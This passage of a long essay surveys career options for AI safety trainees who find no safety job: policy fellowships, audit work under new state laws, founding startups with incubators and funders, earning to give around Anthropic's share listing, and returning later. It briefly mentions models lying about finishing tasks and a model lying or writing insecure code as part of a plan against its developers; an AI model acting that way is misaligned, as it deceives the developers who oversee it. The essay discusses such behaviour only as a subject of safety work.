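For the interpretability trainee, the main drawback is the wait. Horizon and TechCongress had both closed their 2027 rounds before the fellowship ended in November. TechCongress will take applications in summer 2027 for a January 2028 start, but doesn't accept people with only a bachelor's degree and no full-time work experience. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, the trainee could apply in August 2027, train remotely early in 2028 and start at a think tank that summer, about 19 months after the fellowship ended. A trainee with a PhD would wait just as long but could go to an agency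 or Congress, at a much higher salary.

The trainee can use some of that time. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes a remote program that lets graduate students do policy projects alongside their research and supports mid-career professionals while they change fields. The US Tech Force, a federal program, is recruiting about 1,000 technologists for temporary jobs and plans to include AI security. Horizon believes that one more expert can noticeably expand what an office does, because some agencies have only a handful of people working on AI. Horizon was recruiting for its own fellowship when it wrote this, but the staffing problem is real, as the civilian cyber defense agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year while taking on new duties.

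### Jobs from new laws

New state laws may eventually create more jobs in evaluation and compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

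There is little sign of extra hiring so far, but the data are poorly timed to detect it. The postings in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* end about ten weeks after California's law took effect. Over the three years covered, 90 of the 645 AI company postings called for policy skills, and only 44 of all 3,654 postings on the board called for legal skills.

The reporting duties will probably never create many jobs. They apply to only a few very large developers, most of which already employ people to write safety frameworks and respond to incidents. Each company might need a few more staff, and would probably prefer lawyers or people who have handled incidents.

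Audits are more promising because a company can't assign an independent audit to its own employees. Auditors will have to judge whether a developer's tests support its safety claims, and the AI Security Institute's transparency team already does similar work when it reviews companies' risk assessments. A trainee who spends 2027 learning to evaluate models would be well placed to work on the first audits. The number of auditors Illinois will need depends on how thorough each audit must be, and some of the firms that hire them may not exist yet.

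## Founding new organizations

Trainees who can't find a safety role sometimes create one by starting an organization. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup, and funding for new ones has become much easier to find. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But the best-funded programs mostly want founders with a strong record or a plan they have already tested, and few unplaced trainees have either.

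### From a pitch to the first hires

A founder can start with a one-page pitch that names a problem and explains how a new organization would reduce it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS recommends showing the pitch to people in the field before asking for money.

The next step is usually to find a co-founder. A fellowship is a good place to look, since fellows have months to see how others work. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, promises participants in its *AI Safety Incubation Program* time to test how well they work with potential co-founders whose skills complement their own. Matching people is evidently hard, because at least seven of the eleven organizations in Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* had a single named founder.

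The founder then needs money. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. Its Transformative AI Fund aims to fill that gap. Coefficient Giving offers larger grants through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in 2026. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes first grants of $200,000 to $2 million, which last 9 to 18 months and can go to individuals who have not yet set up a legal entity. A founder whose idea is going well after three months can already apply for the next stage, which pays $2 million to $20 million.

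By that stage the project needs a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, which is an existing charity that receives the money on the project's behalf. *Founder Toolkit* lists Ashgro, a sponsor that works specifically with AI safety projects. Founders who expect to earn revenue can sell shares to investors instead.

Hiring is the last step in founding an organization, and many founders ask for too little money to hire many people. Most of the organizations in Catalyze's first cohort sought less than $1 million, and one sought as little as $50,000.

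### What the incubators offer

Catalyze planned its pilot for the first half of 2024, and its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed three months of support for up to 20 participants. According to Catalyze Impact (2025), the program ran in London in the winter of 2024–25, drew more than 200 applicants and led to 11 organizations. Participants reported that it had either made their organization possible or saved them 11 months on average. Founders can only guess how long they would have taken alone, and having just received free help may lead them to overestimate the time saved.

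Seldon Labs, in San Francisco, invests in companies that work on AI security and assurance. The companies in its first batch together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon, co-founder Esben Kran claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is under 6% of the total. He also credited Seldon with one company's successful funding round but didn't give its size. For the second batch, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* advertised investments of up to $500,000. Six teams reached Seldon's demo day in April 2026.

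Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, offers founders six months of desks, advice and introductions to funders. It takes no equity and provides no money. It expects most teams to arrive with funding and requires them to have decided what to build. Its previous program, the Constellation Incubator, was open to "pre-idea entrepreneurs", people who wanted to found something but did not yet know what. Constellation now directs such people to a fellowship. The change makes sense for Constellation, which sees plenty of support elsewhere for people exploring ideas, but it removed one of the few incubators that a trainee could enter without an idea.

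Halcyon Futures is both a nonprofit and an investment firm. It makes grants, invests in companies and helps create new ones, but it looks for "accomplished leaders", according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. Granted AI, a grants directory, credits it with 20 organizations that together raised over $350 million within two years. That averages more than $17 million each, although a few large funding rounds could account for most of the total.

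MATS opened its own track for founders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that the field has more promising ideas than people able to run them, and that money is growing faster than organizations can use it. A mentor from BlueDot Impact offers at least two half-hour meetings a week, and expects fellows to choose a project in the first week or two and spend the rest of the program building it. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* introduces two more mentors, who want fellows to arrive with rough ideas but don't expect a polished pitch. Of all these programs, this one probably suits a recent trainee best, but one mentor asks for either a record of running AI safety programs or impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy.

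| Program | Length | Money | Intake | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, first cohort | Three months planned | Stipend on request | 11 organizations | Average of 11 months saved, by participants' estimates |
| Seldon Labs, second batch | January to April 2026 | Investment of up to $500,000 | 6 teams | First batch raised over $10 million |
| Constellation Founders Residency | January to July 2027 | None | 3 to 6 teams | Not yet started |
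| Halcyon Futures | Varies | Grants and investments, set case by case | 20 organizations in two years | Over $350 million raised |
| MATS founding track | 10 weeks, plus a possible 6 to 12 months | $5,000 a month | Not published | First cohort due to finish on December 4, 2026 |

A fellow who finished a program in November 2026 had already missed Constellation's deadline for January. EA Funds aims to accept applications all year, so a small grant to test an idea is the most realistic way to start.

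### Apollo Research, TamperSec and Luthien

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is probably the best-known organization to come out of a training program. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, co-founded it in London in 2023. In a debate among readers of Kidd's essay about whether founders need experience, one reader asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced at the start. Kidd named Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began. Another reader objected that Akin's experience was not in AI safety. Apollo's success is therefore some evidence for pairing a researcher who is new to running an organization with an experienced manager, but weaker evidence that a trainee can succeed without experience in either management or AI safety.

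TamperSec builds a secure box for AI chips. If someone tampers with the hardware, even at the nanometer scale, the box erases a secret key that proves the hardware is intact. Governments could use such a device to check that other countries were complying with an AI treaty. The founder, Jonathan Happel, had a decade of product development experience and began working on TamperSec full-time in September 2024. By the end of Catalyze's program, TamperSec had built two versions of the hardware with help from four organizations, including a philanthropic fund and a second incubator, and was seeking up to $1.5 million more for engineering. Kidd later listed it among startups with venture capital.

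Luthien has moved from grants toward investors. Jai Dhyani, a machine learning engineer with more than a decade of experience, founded it to turn research on AI control into tools that companies can use. When it left Catalyze's program, it had a seed grant covering part of the $500,000 it wanted to employ several engineers and a product manager. In April 2026, more than a year after its first incubator, it was still looking for backers and pitched at Seldon's demo day.

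Happel and Dhyani had each worked for about ten years before founding anything. An experienced engineer who found no job after a fellowship could follow their example, but a new graduate would have much more trouble.

### The 10% figure

MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety startups and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. If the 10% refers to all 527 alumni, about 53 people are founders, fewer than two per initiative.

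The figure has the same weaknesses as MATS's other alumni data. It also covers only active startups, which leaves out alumni whose organizations have closed, so the share who tried to found one must be higher. It doesn't measure how often unplaced trainees become founders, since some of the 53 may have turned down jobs to start their organizations. Kidd believes most of the 53 were already interested in founding something, and describes MATS's encouragement at the time as little more than a short talk in each program and an offer to chat.

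### Do startups create enough jobs for other trainees?

Kidd argues that the field rewards research with more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so people who could build organizations become researchers instead. Kidd considers this a loss because a good founder recruits and trains many others. When Kidd wrote, applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year and the number of working researchers by 25%. At 25% a year, the field would grow to about six times its size then in eight years. Kidd wants it to grow 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. Kidd runs a training program and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

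A reader of the essay argued that a new employee may only take a job the next candidate would have filled, but an organization and all its jobs might never exist without its founder. EA Funds believes the field has many ways to train people but too few organizations to employ them.

How much a startup helps depends on how many people it hires beyond its founders. In a program with 100 fellows and MATS's published rates, ten would become founders, enough for five two-person startups, and 20 would end up outside safety work. If all 20 wanted a safety role, each startup would have to create jobs for four of them. But startups also hire experienced people and graduates of other programs. If only one hire in four came from the 20, each startup would have to make 16 hires to employ its four.

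The startup must also last long enough for its trainees to become established. Suppose each of the four trainees needs three years of work, or 12 years in total, and the startup hires one every six months, beginning six months after it opens. After T years, where T is at least two, it has provided 4T − 5 years of work, so it reaches 12 after four and a quarter years. If half the startups close after two years, each of those will have provided only three years of work. To bring the average up to 12, each surviving startup must provide 21 years of work, which it reaches six and a half years after opening.

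Most programs probably produce fewer founders than MATS and leave more people unplaced. If 2% of fellows become founders and 40% want a safety role but don't get one, 100 fellows produce one two-founder startup and 40 people who need jobs. With the same hiring pattern, that startup would have to make 160 hires to employ all 40.

Even 16 hires would cost much more than most new founders ask for. Live Theory, an organization in Catalyze's cohort, wanted up to $500,000 to support about four full-time people, or $125,000 each. At that rate, 16 employees and two founders would cost $2.25 million a year. A startup of that size would need a second-stage grant from Coefficient Giving or a substantial investment. Two founders living on a $100,000 grant probably won't hire anyone.

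New organizations could also open up jobs elsewhere. If a startup hires a researcher from an established organization, that organization may hire a trainee as a replacement. A founder who would otherwise have taken a safety job also makes that job available to someone else.

AI could mean that new organizations create even fewer jobs. Another company in Catalyze's cohort, whose name was not yet public, expected over 99% of its employees to be AIs. A third organization, Lyra Research, sought $100,000, mainly for the computing needed to run AI agents that would do safety research. Both may be useful without offering many jobs.

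Existing organizations can also grow. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied to Kidd that anyone who only wants the field to employ more people could help Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large organization recruit them, though Habryka thinks the results would often be bad. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research organization that is roughly tripling its capacity. That expansion may well create more jobs than several new startups. Kidd still thinks a great founder would achieve more by starting something new, which is plausible for exceptional founders but less so for the average pair of trainees.

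### Experience and competition for senior people

Neel Nanda generally advises people to get some experience in the field before founding an organization. Unlike a junior employee, a founder has no manager to ask which problem matters, and may get no clear sign for years that they chose the wrong one. Nanda expects most attempts to start interpretability organizations to fail, and struggled to think of a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

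Kidd agrees that strong researchers should lead research organizations, but thinks people learn to found organizations mainly by doing it. Kidd notes that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and he became one of the field's most influential mentors. Mentoring is an imperfect comparison, because a new mentor joins a program that other people run. Kidd's better argument is that training programs, advocacy groups and product companies don't need a founder with research skills. Other readers answered that advocates still have to understand what they advocate, and that someone who doesn't know the field can't build it.

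New organizations also compete for the same few experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that heads of operations are especially scarce and that an organization may be unable to grow without one. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety. If a startup hires a research manager away from a larger group, it may be able to take on one more junior while the larger group loses places for several. The same review finds no systematic data on whether the field lacks founders.

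Competition for funders has changed since Kidd wrote the essay, which asked funders to invite proposals for new organizations. Project Tailwind now does so, using talent scouts and paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters to find such people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

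New organizations are now limited more by funders' time than by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $100,000 each, that would take more than 300 grants. Large funders therefore have good reason to prefer a few experienced founders with big plans. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the people who should found organizations now work at frontier AI companies.

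Another objection is that asking around for ideas produces copies of existing organizations. One reader argued that a founder should work on a problem everyone else has missed, and that incubators, pitches and calls for proposals push people toward ideas the field already accepts, such as a fifth company that tests models. Kidd sees only three or four decent-sized evaluation organizations and thinks there is room for more, since a new one could specialize in biology, cyberattacks or manipulation. Kidd is probably right about evaluation, because evaluators must check for so many dangers. The objection is stronger for a trainee who chooses a subject mainly because a funder has listed it.

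Nobody has published survival rates for AI safety startups, so a founder can't tell whether the typical one lasts one year or five. Catalyze's cohort would be a good place to start measuring them, because all 11 organizations finished the program at about the same time. Funders expect many failures. EA Funds thinks most of its grants will achieve little and hopes that a few great successes will make up for the rest. Kidd likewise thinks many startups would fail in a healthy field.

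A funder can spread that risk over 50 grants, but a trainee has only one career at a time, and anyone they hire shares the risk. Another reader of Kidd's essay doubted that the logic works even for funders, because an investor can't lose more than they put in, while a misguided safety organization can do much more harm than its budget would suggest. Kidd thinks most startups are too small to do serious damage, apart from a new frontier AI company or an advocacy group that discredits the cause.

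A less risky option is to start a team inside an existing organization. An unplaced trainee with a good idea would get experienced colleagues and would not have to set up payroll before starting the work. Coefficient Giving accepts proposals for new teams and advises founders to speak first to anyone already working on the problem.

### Nonprofits, companies and their investors

Founders must also choose between starting a nonprofit and a company. In Catalyze's cohort, at least five organizations were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, and at least three were companies. Three of the five were also considering a for-profit form or were open to one later.

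A nonprofit can do work that no customer will pay for, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, but it can't use sales to judge whether the work is useful. One of Kidd's readers argued that nonprofits are guided instead by funders, AI companies and whatever has prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. A group that wants to grow very large depends mostly on Coefficient Giving, so the reader thought it would shift toward work that Coefficient Giving and the AI companies like. EA Funds and other new funders may weaken that pressure, but they are still much smaller.

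A company can raise money faster and support itself once it has customers, but it may earn more from work other than safety. Suppose a startup sells tests that catch AI agents lying about whether they finished a task. Its main customers are AI developers, and there aren't many of them. They might pay more for a training environment, a set of automatically scored tasks that a model practices on, because it would improve their next model. Investors who need rapid growth will favor the larger market, and after a few funding rounds they may hold enough shares or board seats to insist on it.

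Habryka thinks young people encouraged to found safety organizations will end up selling environments for training AI models by default. For example, a startup could sell an environment in which a model learns to navigate Wikipedia. The startup could advertise it as a way to reduce false answers, but its main effect would be to make the model more capable.

Kidd knew of only two companies with roots in AI safety that build such training data, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. This is reassuring about the field as a whole but less so about companies, since many of the 150 are nonprofits with no investors. Habryka noted that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

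Another reader thought safety-related training environments do more good than harm. Current models often lie or write insecure code for ordinary reasons, so developers have trouble noticing when a model does so as part of a plan against them. If training removed most of the ordinary cases, the remaining ones would stand out. This argument supports environments designed to teach honesty, but gives little support to those that mainly teach a model to finish more tasks.

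Seldon names drift away from safety as one of the most likely ways its program could fail. Kran says Seldon blocked a "predatory investor" who might have had a 40% chance of destroying the mission of one of its first companies within two years. The percentage is a guess by someone with a stake in the company, but the incident is a rare public example of a safety startup coming close to accepting the wrong investor. Seldon also helped founders move to more viable business models, which can help a company's mission survive but can also gradually replace it.

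Seldon helped its companies re-incorporate as public benefit corporations, and Coefficient Giving requires this legal form of any company it funds. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a public purpose written into its charter, so they can lawfully turn down a more profitable product. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The legal form therefore protects founders who keep control much better than founders who have sold most of the company.

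## Work outside the field, earning to give and later returns

A trainee who leaves AI safety can return to software engineering, research in another subject or an earlier profession. Some then donate part of their pay to the field, and some come back later with more experience. Nobody has counted how many do each, so the evidence comes mainly from people who wrote about leaving. Several of them were programmers, who can usually find other work more easily than most people.

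### Why people leave

It is often hard to tell whether someone left because they ran out of money or because they weren't good enough at the work. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a programmer in southern Japan who had settled on $5,000 a month as his pay as a researcher. That had to cover his own social insurance and savings for gaps between grants. AI Safety Camp accepted him for 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find funding for the months the camp ran.

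He blamed himself more than the funders. His formal education had ended with a bachelor's degree, and months of self-study had not filled the gaps in his mathematics and machine learning. He lived far from other researchers, so he had few chances to meet people who could recommend him. He also changed topics so often that he kept starting from scratch.

Other people leave because nobody makes them an offer. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a former software developer in Canada who took a master's degree to work on AI policy. The author wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, summarized safety research for a senior official and completed a government internship. They applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organizations connected with a major international report on AI safety, but did not get a single interview. They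 gave up a year after the internship ended.

Officials and doctoral students had said this author sounded extremely well qualified, but such encouragement is weak evidence when it comes from people who aren't hiring. The author had no good answer to a question on one application about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. They had also assumed that an obvious need for people who understood both AI and policy meant that jobs existed.

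Doubts about fit can come from an employer or from the work itself. *Faked out*, by someone who worked in safety and risk, describes being rejected for having too little technical readiness, commitment and relevant experience. The author accepted the technical criticism because they had been unable to explain how their own app ran on two kinds of phone. The programmer in Japan came to doubt his fit on his own. He enjoyed software because he could tell whether it worked, while research always left him unsure whether he was doing anything useful.

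Some people stop believing that the work can succeed. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, by someone who had once considered AI safety a good fit, argues that people overestimate tiny probabilities, partly because writing out all the zeros looks absurd. It says there is a good argument that the chance of the work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰. That is far too confident. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the work would then have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the overall chance is at least one in 100,000. A more serious doubt is that people worried about AI may have made the danger worse, for example by drawing attention and talent to AI. At least one person considered leaving mainly for that reason.

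People who find safety jobs may still leave them. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Senior people also leave, and they can't always explain why in full. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, mrinank writes that confidentiality agreements prevented the former head of safeguards research from sharing two internal documents that went into more detail.

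People's reasons for leaving affect how likely they are to return. A grant or a job offer could bring back someone who ran out of money, but probably not someone who thinks the work is hopeless. Many people have several reasons, though. The programmer in Japan, for example, also wanted to do something fun after four years of doing what he thought he should. The reason people give in public may be the least painful one.

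### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. Unlike someone who just leaves the field, the donor chooses the job partly for its pay and commits to giving away a certain share. The programmer in Japan considered it, along with saving enough to retire early and do safety work unpaid.

An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and gives away 20% donates $60,000. In early 2024, Arb Research used the Long-Term Future Fund's grant records to estimate that a year of funding for an AI safety researcher cost about $80,000. At that rate, the engineer's annual donation would fund one researcher for about nine months.

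Today's cost depends on what the money has to cover. The table compares the 2024 estimate with budgets from MATS and Live Theory, an organization in Catalyze's cohort.

| One year of work | Cost | Share that $60,000 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded researcher, early 2024 | $80,000 | 75% |
| MATS fellow, stipend only, winter 2027 rate | $77,000 | 78% |
| Full-time person at Live Theory, 2025 | $125,000 | 48% |
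| MATS fellow, stipend and computing, autumn 2026 rates | $156,000 | 38% |
| Technical employee at a private organization, base salary, early 2024 | $200,000 to $300,000 | 20% to 30% |

For technical research, the best current figure is probably $156,000 a year per fellow, because experiments on language models need a lot of computing. This covers a $5,000 stipend and $8,000 of computing each month, but not housing or the mentor's time. At that rate, the engineer's $60,000 pays for about four and a half months of research.

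Most new graduates earn much less than $300,000. Someone earning $120,000 who gives the same 20% donates $24,000, which covers less than two months. Earning to give therefore suits experienced engineers best.

The field already has more trained people than junior openings, so a former trainee who couldn't find a safety role has good reason to donate to organizations that would hire someone rather than to training programs. Training does produce more people for the same money. Arb estimated that each new researcher from AI Safety Camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000, so $60,000 would produce between two and five.

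Earning to give also looks better when the alternative is a grant. A trainee who lives on an $80,000 grant uses $80,000 of the field's money, while one who takes the engineering job adds $60,000, a difference of $140,000 a year. If funders could spend that money equally well elsewhere, the trainee's research would have to be worth 1.75 times as much as the average grant-funded researcher's to match earning to give ($140,000 ÷ $80,000). In 2026 they probably can't, because large funders have more money than time to evaluate projects. Some of the $140,000 might sit unspent for a year or more, so the trainee's research can be worth less than 1.75 times the average and still justify the grant.

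### What Anthropic's listing does to a small donation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. About half of its staff are in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares. By the close on November 23, a lower share price had reduced the combined value to about $70 billion.

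If just 1% of that reached AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $70 million a year. Nearly 1,200 engineers would each have to give $60,000 a year to match it.

The true share could be much higher. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on these donors, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged at least 10% of his income to effective charities. But effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits in both areas that hope to receive some of the money.

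Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. A historian of philanthropy told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

Little of the staff money is available yet because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could take years to reach a working charity.

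A small donation is therefore likely to do more before the large ones arrive. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman estimated that a $100,000 gift in December 2025 would increase funding by 9% that year but only 1% the next. Those percentages imply that other funding would grow from about $1.1 million to $10 million. Kaufman decided to give more right away, while accepting that Anthropic could fail or its employees could prefer other causes. A trainee who starts a job in 2027 can't do the same, because most of their donations will come after Anthropic's staff are free to sell their shares.

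Small donors keep an advantage where large ones can't or won't give. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from a private foundation, which US law largely keeps out of lobbying, and Anthropic's match applies to ordinary charities but not to lobbying groups. An engineer can give directly to a lobbying group, though without a tax deduction. Before the listing, Coefficient Giving estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal spending on AI safety. If so, $60,000 given to those opportunities would do as much good as another $120,000 to $300,000 of Coefficient Giving's spending.

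A former trainee who donates from an unrelated job also avoids the conflict of interest facing a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares. The shareholder has a financial reason to prefer technical research to a campaign for halting AI development, even if they try to ignore it. The former trainee may also know former classmates who need $5,000 to finish a project, and can decide in an evening whether to help.

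Earning to give may still be useful, because large new sources of funding can fail. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, promised AI safety a great deal of new money, and some people left well-paid jobs from which they had been donating. The exchange collapsed within months, leaving more people competing for much less funding. Anthropic is a very different company, but its shares fell from $111.50 at the opening to $87.64 within three trading sessions.

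The match also makes Anthropic an unusually effective place to earn to give. If an employee pledges $60,000 in shares, the company adds $60,000 for newer staff and $180,000 for longer-serving staff. An engineer there would still have to weigh the donation against the possibility that the job may speed up frontier AI.

### Coming back with experience

The programmer in Japan came back sooner than he had expected. He announced in March 2020 that he was leaving, and by October he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp. The LessWrong version of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now mentions projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, which handles accounting, grants and human resources for AI safety projects. He seems to have returned in an operations role.

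That would fit his account of his strengths. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about building good software, writing well and working professionally, but less about mathematics and research, where he had spent four years trying to compete. Trainees who leave after failing to become researchers may likewise find it easier to return to safety work in engineering, operations or management than to try research again.

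Work in industry can also lead to safety research. In *Switching to AI safety*, Irpan (2024) describes moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics. Irpan spends only moderate time with the AI safety community and has no account on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field discusses its work, so a candidate doesn't always have to stay immersed in the community. But Irpan's eight years were in machine learning research, and the same time spent on unrelated software would have been much less useful.

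Because safety employers mostly want experienced people, a few years in the right industry job should make a trainee a stronger candidate. But many experienced people find the field very hard to enter. Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, policy, technology and operations, described it as the most complicated career change they had made. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Another career changer sent 51 applications between the start of 2024 and April 2025 and received 50 rejections.

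Competition explains part of this. One organization received 670 applications for one job on special projects. Employers also have trouble judging experience from other fields. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in government, heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI safety, although responding to new health threats takes a lot of improvisation. Some employers ask candidates which AI safety events and programs they have attended, but attendance is weak evidence of how well someone can run a finance department.

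These accounts probably make the move look harder than it is, since people who changed careers easily have less reason to discuss it. Returning trainees should also have an easier time than newcomers, because they know the field's vocabulary, have a fellowship on their résumé and may have a former mentor who can vouch for them.

Successif and High Impact Professionals both advise experienced people on this kind of move, and the latter also keeps a directory of candidates. Advisers can help people describe their experience in terms that safety employers recognize and steer them away from jobs they are unlikely to get, but they can't do much about 670 people applying for one place. For someone who needs time to retrain, a BlueDot career transition grant could replace a salary for some months.

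Skills and contacts fade during years away, and motivation may too. When the programmer in Japan left, he worried most that he would forget machine learning for the third time. One suggestion is to treat people like him as a reserve, inviting them to conferences and helping them keep up with research so that employers can call on them if funding suddenly grows, which Anthropic's listing could cause. Another is to work three or four days a week in an ordinary job, if the employer allows it, and spend the rest on safety projects, which would keep skills and contacts fresh.

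### A return after three years

The main risk of planning to return to safety work later is that the most important work may be over by then. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there isn't even time to write papers. That person would see little point in spending three years at a software company first.

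Suppose a trainee has two options. They can keep applying, with a 50% chance of starting a safety job after one year and no chance after that. Or they can spend three years in industry and then six months looking for a safety job, with a 60% chance of getting one and being 1.5 times as productive in it. The percentages are only illustrative. The table shows the average years of ordinary safety work each option produces if such work stops mattering after three years or after fifteen.

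| | Work matters for 3 years | Work matters for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep applying | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 |
| Industry first, then return | 0 | 0.6 × 1.5 × 11.5 = 10.4 |

The two options are equal at a horizon of about six and a half years. Over a shorter horizon, the trainee does better to keep applying. Over fifteen years, going into industry first is clearly better, but only if the trainee comes back and has learned something useful. If the chance of a successful return is 40% instead of 60%, going into industry first produces 6.9 years and loses its advantage. It also loses this advantage if the chance stays at 60% but the industry job adds nothing to the trainee's productivity.

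Over three years, people with high salaries can contribute more research by donating than by continuing to apply for safety roles. An engineer who gives $60,000 a year donates $180,000, enough to fund about 1.2 years of research at $156,000 a year. That is slightly more than the one year of research expected from continuing to apply, provided that recipients can spend the money in time. A graduate earning $120,000 would give $72,000 over the same period, enough for less than half a year of research, and would do better to keep looking for a safety role.

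A trainee can apply for safety roles while working in industry. If they expect safety work to matter for only three years, they should look for a job they can leave at short notice and start applying again at once. If they expect it to matter for fifteen, they can choose a job mainly for what it teaches, even if it leaves no time for applications in the first two years.

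## Whether commitment to safety survives in other jobs

A trainee who plans to work in industry for three years and then return to safety is assuming they will still want to. Nobody has published a study that follows safety trainees into other jobs to see how many lose interest. The closest evidence comes from effective altruism, where estimated losses range from about 1% a year among the most involved people to about 15% in a looser group. Employees of frontier AI companies have resigned, signed letters and criticized their employers over safety, so concern can clearly survive in those jobs, but it's much harder to tell how often it does.

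### Value drift and its look-alikes

Value drift is a change in someone's motivation or values that their earlier self would not have endorsed. Suppose a former fellow joins a frontier AI company as an engineer, intending to move to safety work after two years. Five years later they are still training models and no longer apply for safety roles. Value drift is one possible explanation, but there are others.

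The engineer may have changed their mind for good reasons, since five years of close contact with the models could have given them evidence that a danger is smaller than they had thought. One test is whether their earlier self would have agreed after seeing the same evidence. Outsiders can't easily apply this test because much of the evidence is confidential, and the engineer may be a poor judge of their own case. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, planned to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views on AI, but he refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

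The engineer may also have kept the same values but lost the chance to act on them. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* calls this "lifestyle drift", a change in circumstances that makes it hard to live by one's values. Many unplaced trainees are in this position from the start, because they wanted a safety role and nobody hired them. Other people's assumptions can make it worse. After one member of the effective altruism movement had a baby, acquaintances assumed the new parent no longer cared about having a large impact. The parent suspected they had missed opportunities as a result, since people often share openings informally. Former classmates could likewise stop telling someone who takes a product job about safety openings.

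A company's staff can become less concerned about safety on average without anyone changing their mind. Trainees who are less committed to safety may be more willing to take capabilities roles, and those who are more committed may leave sooner. If 40 of a company's 100 engineers are worried about AI and 20 of them resign, the worried share of the remaining staff falls from 40% to 25%. Surveys taken before and after the resignations would seem to show that working there had weakened engineers' commitment.

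### How a job could weaken commitment

Colleagues are the most obvious influence on whether commitment to safety survives. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted about frontier AI companies warned that employees' views may change because of the people around them rather than for reasons they would endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It also warns that although staff will mostly be sincere when they describe the good their company does, they work there partly because they believe in its decisions.

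The effect may differ between companies. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, someone at Anthropic could keep all their beliefs about the danger of AI and still gradually stop thinking that they should do anything differently.

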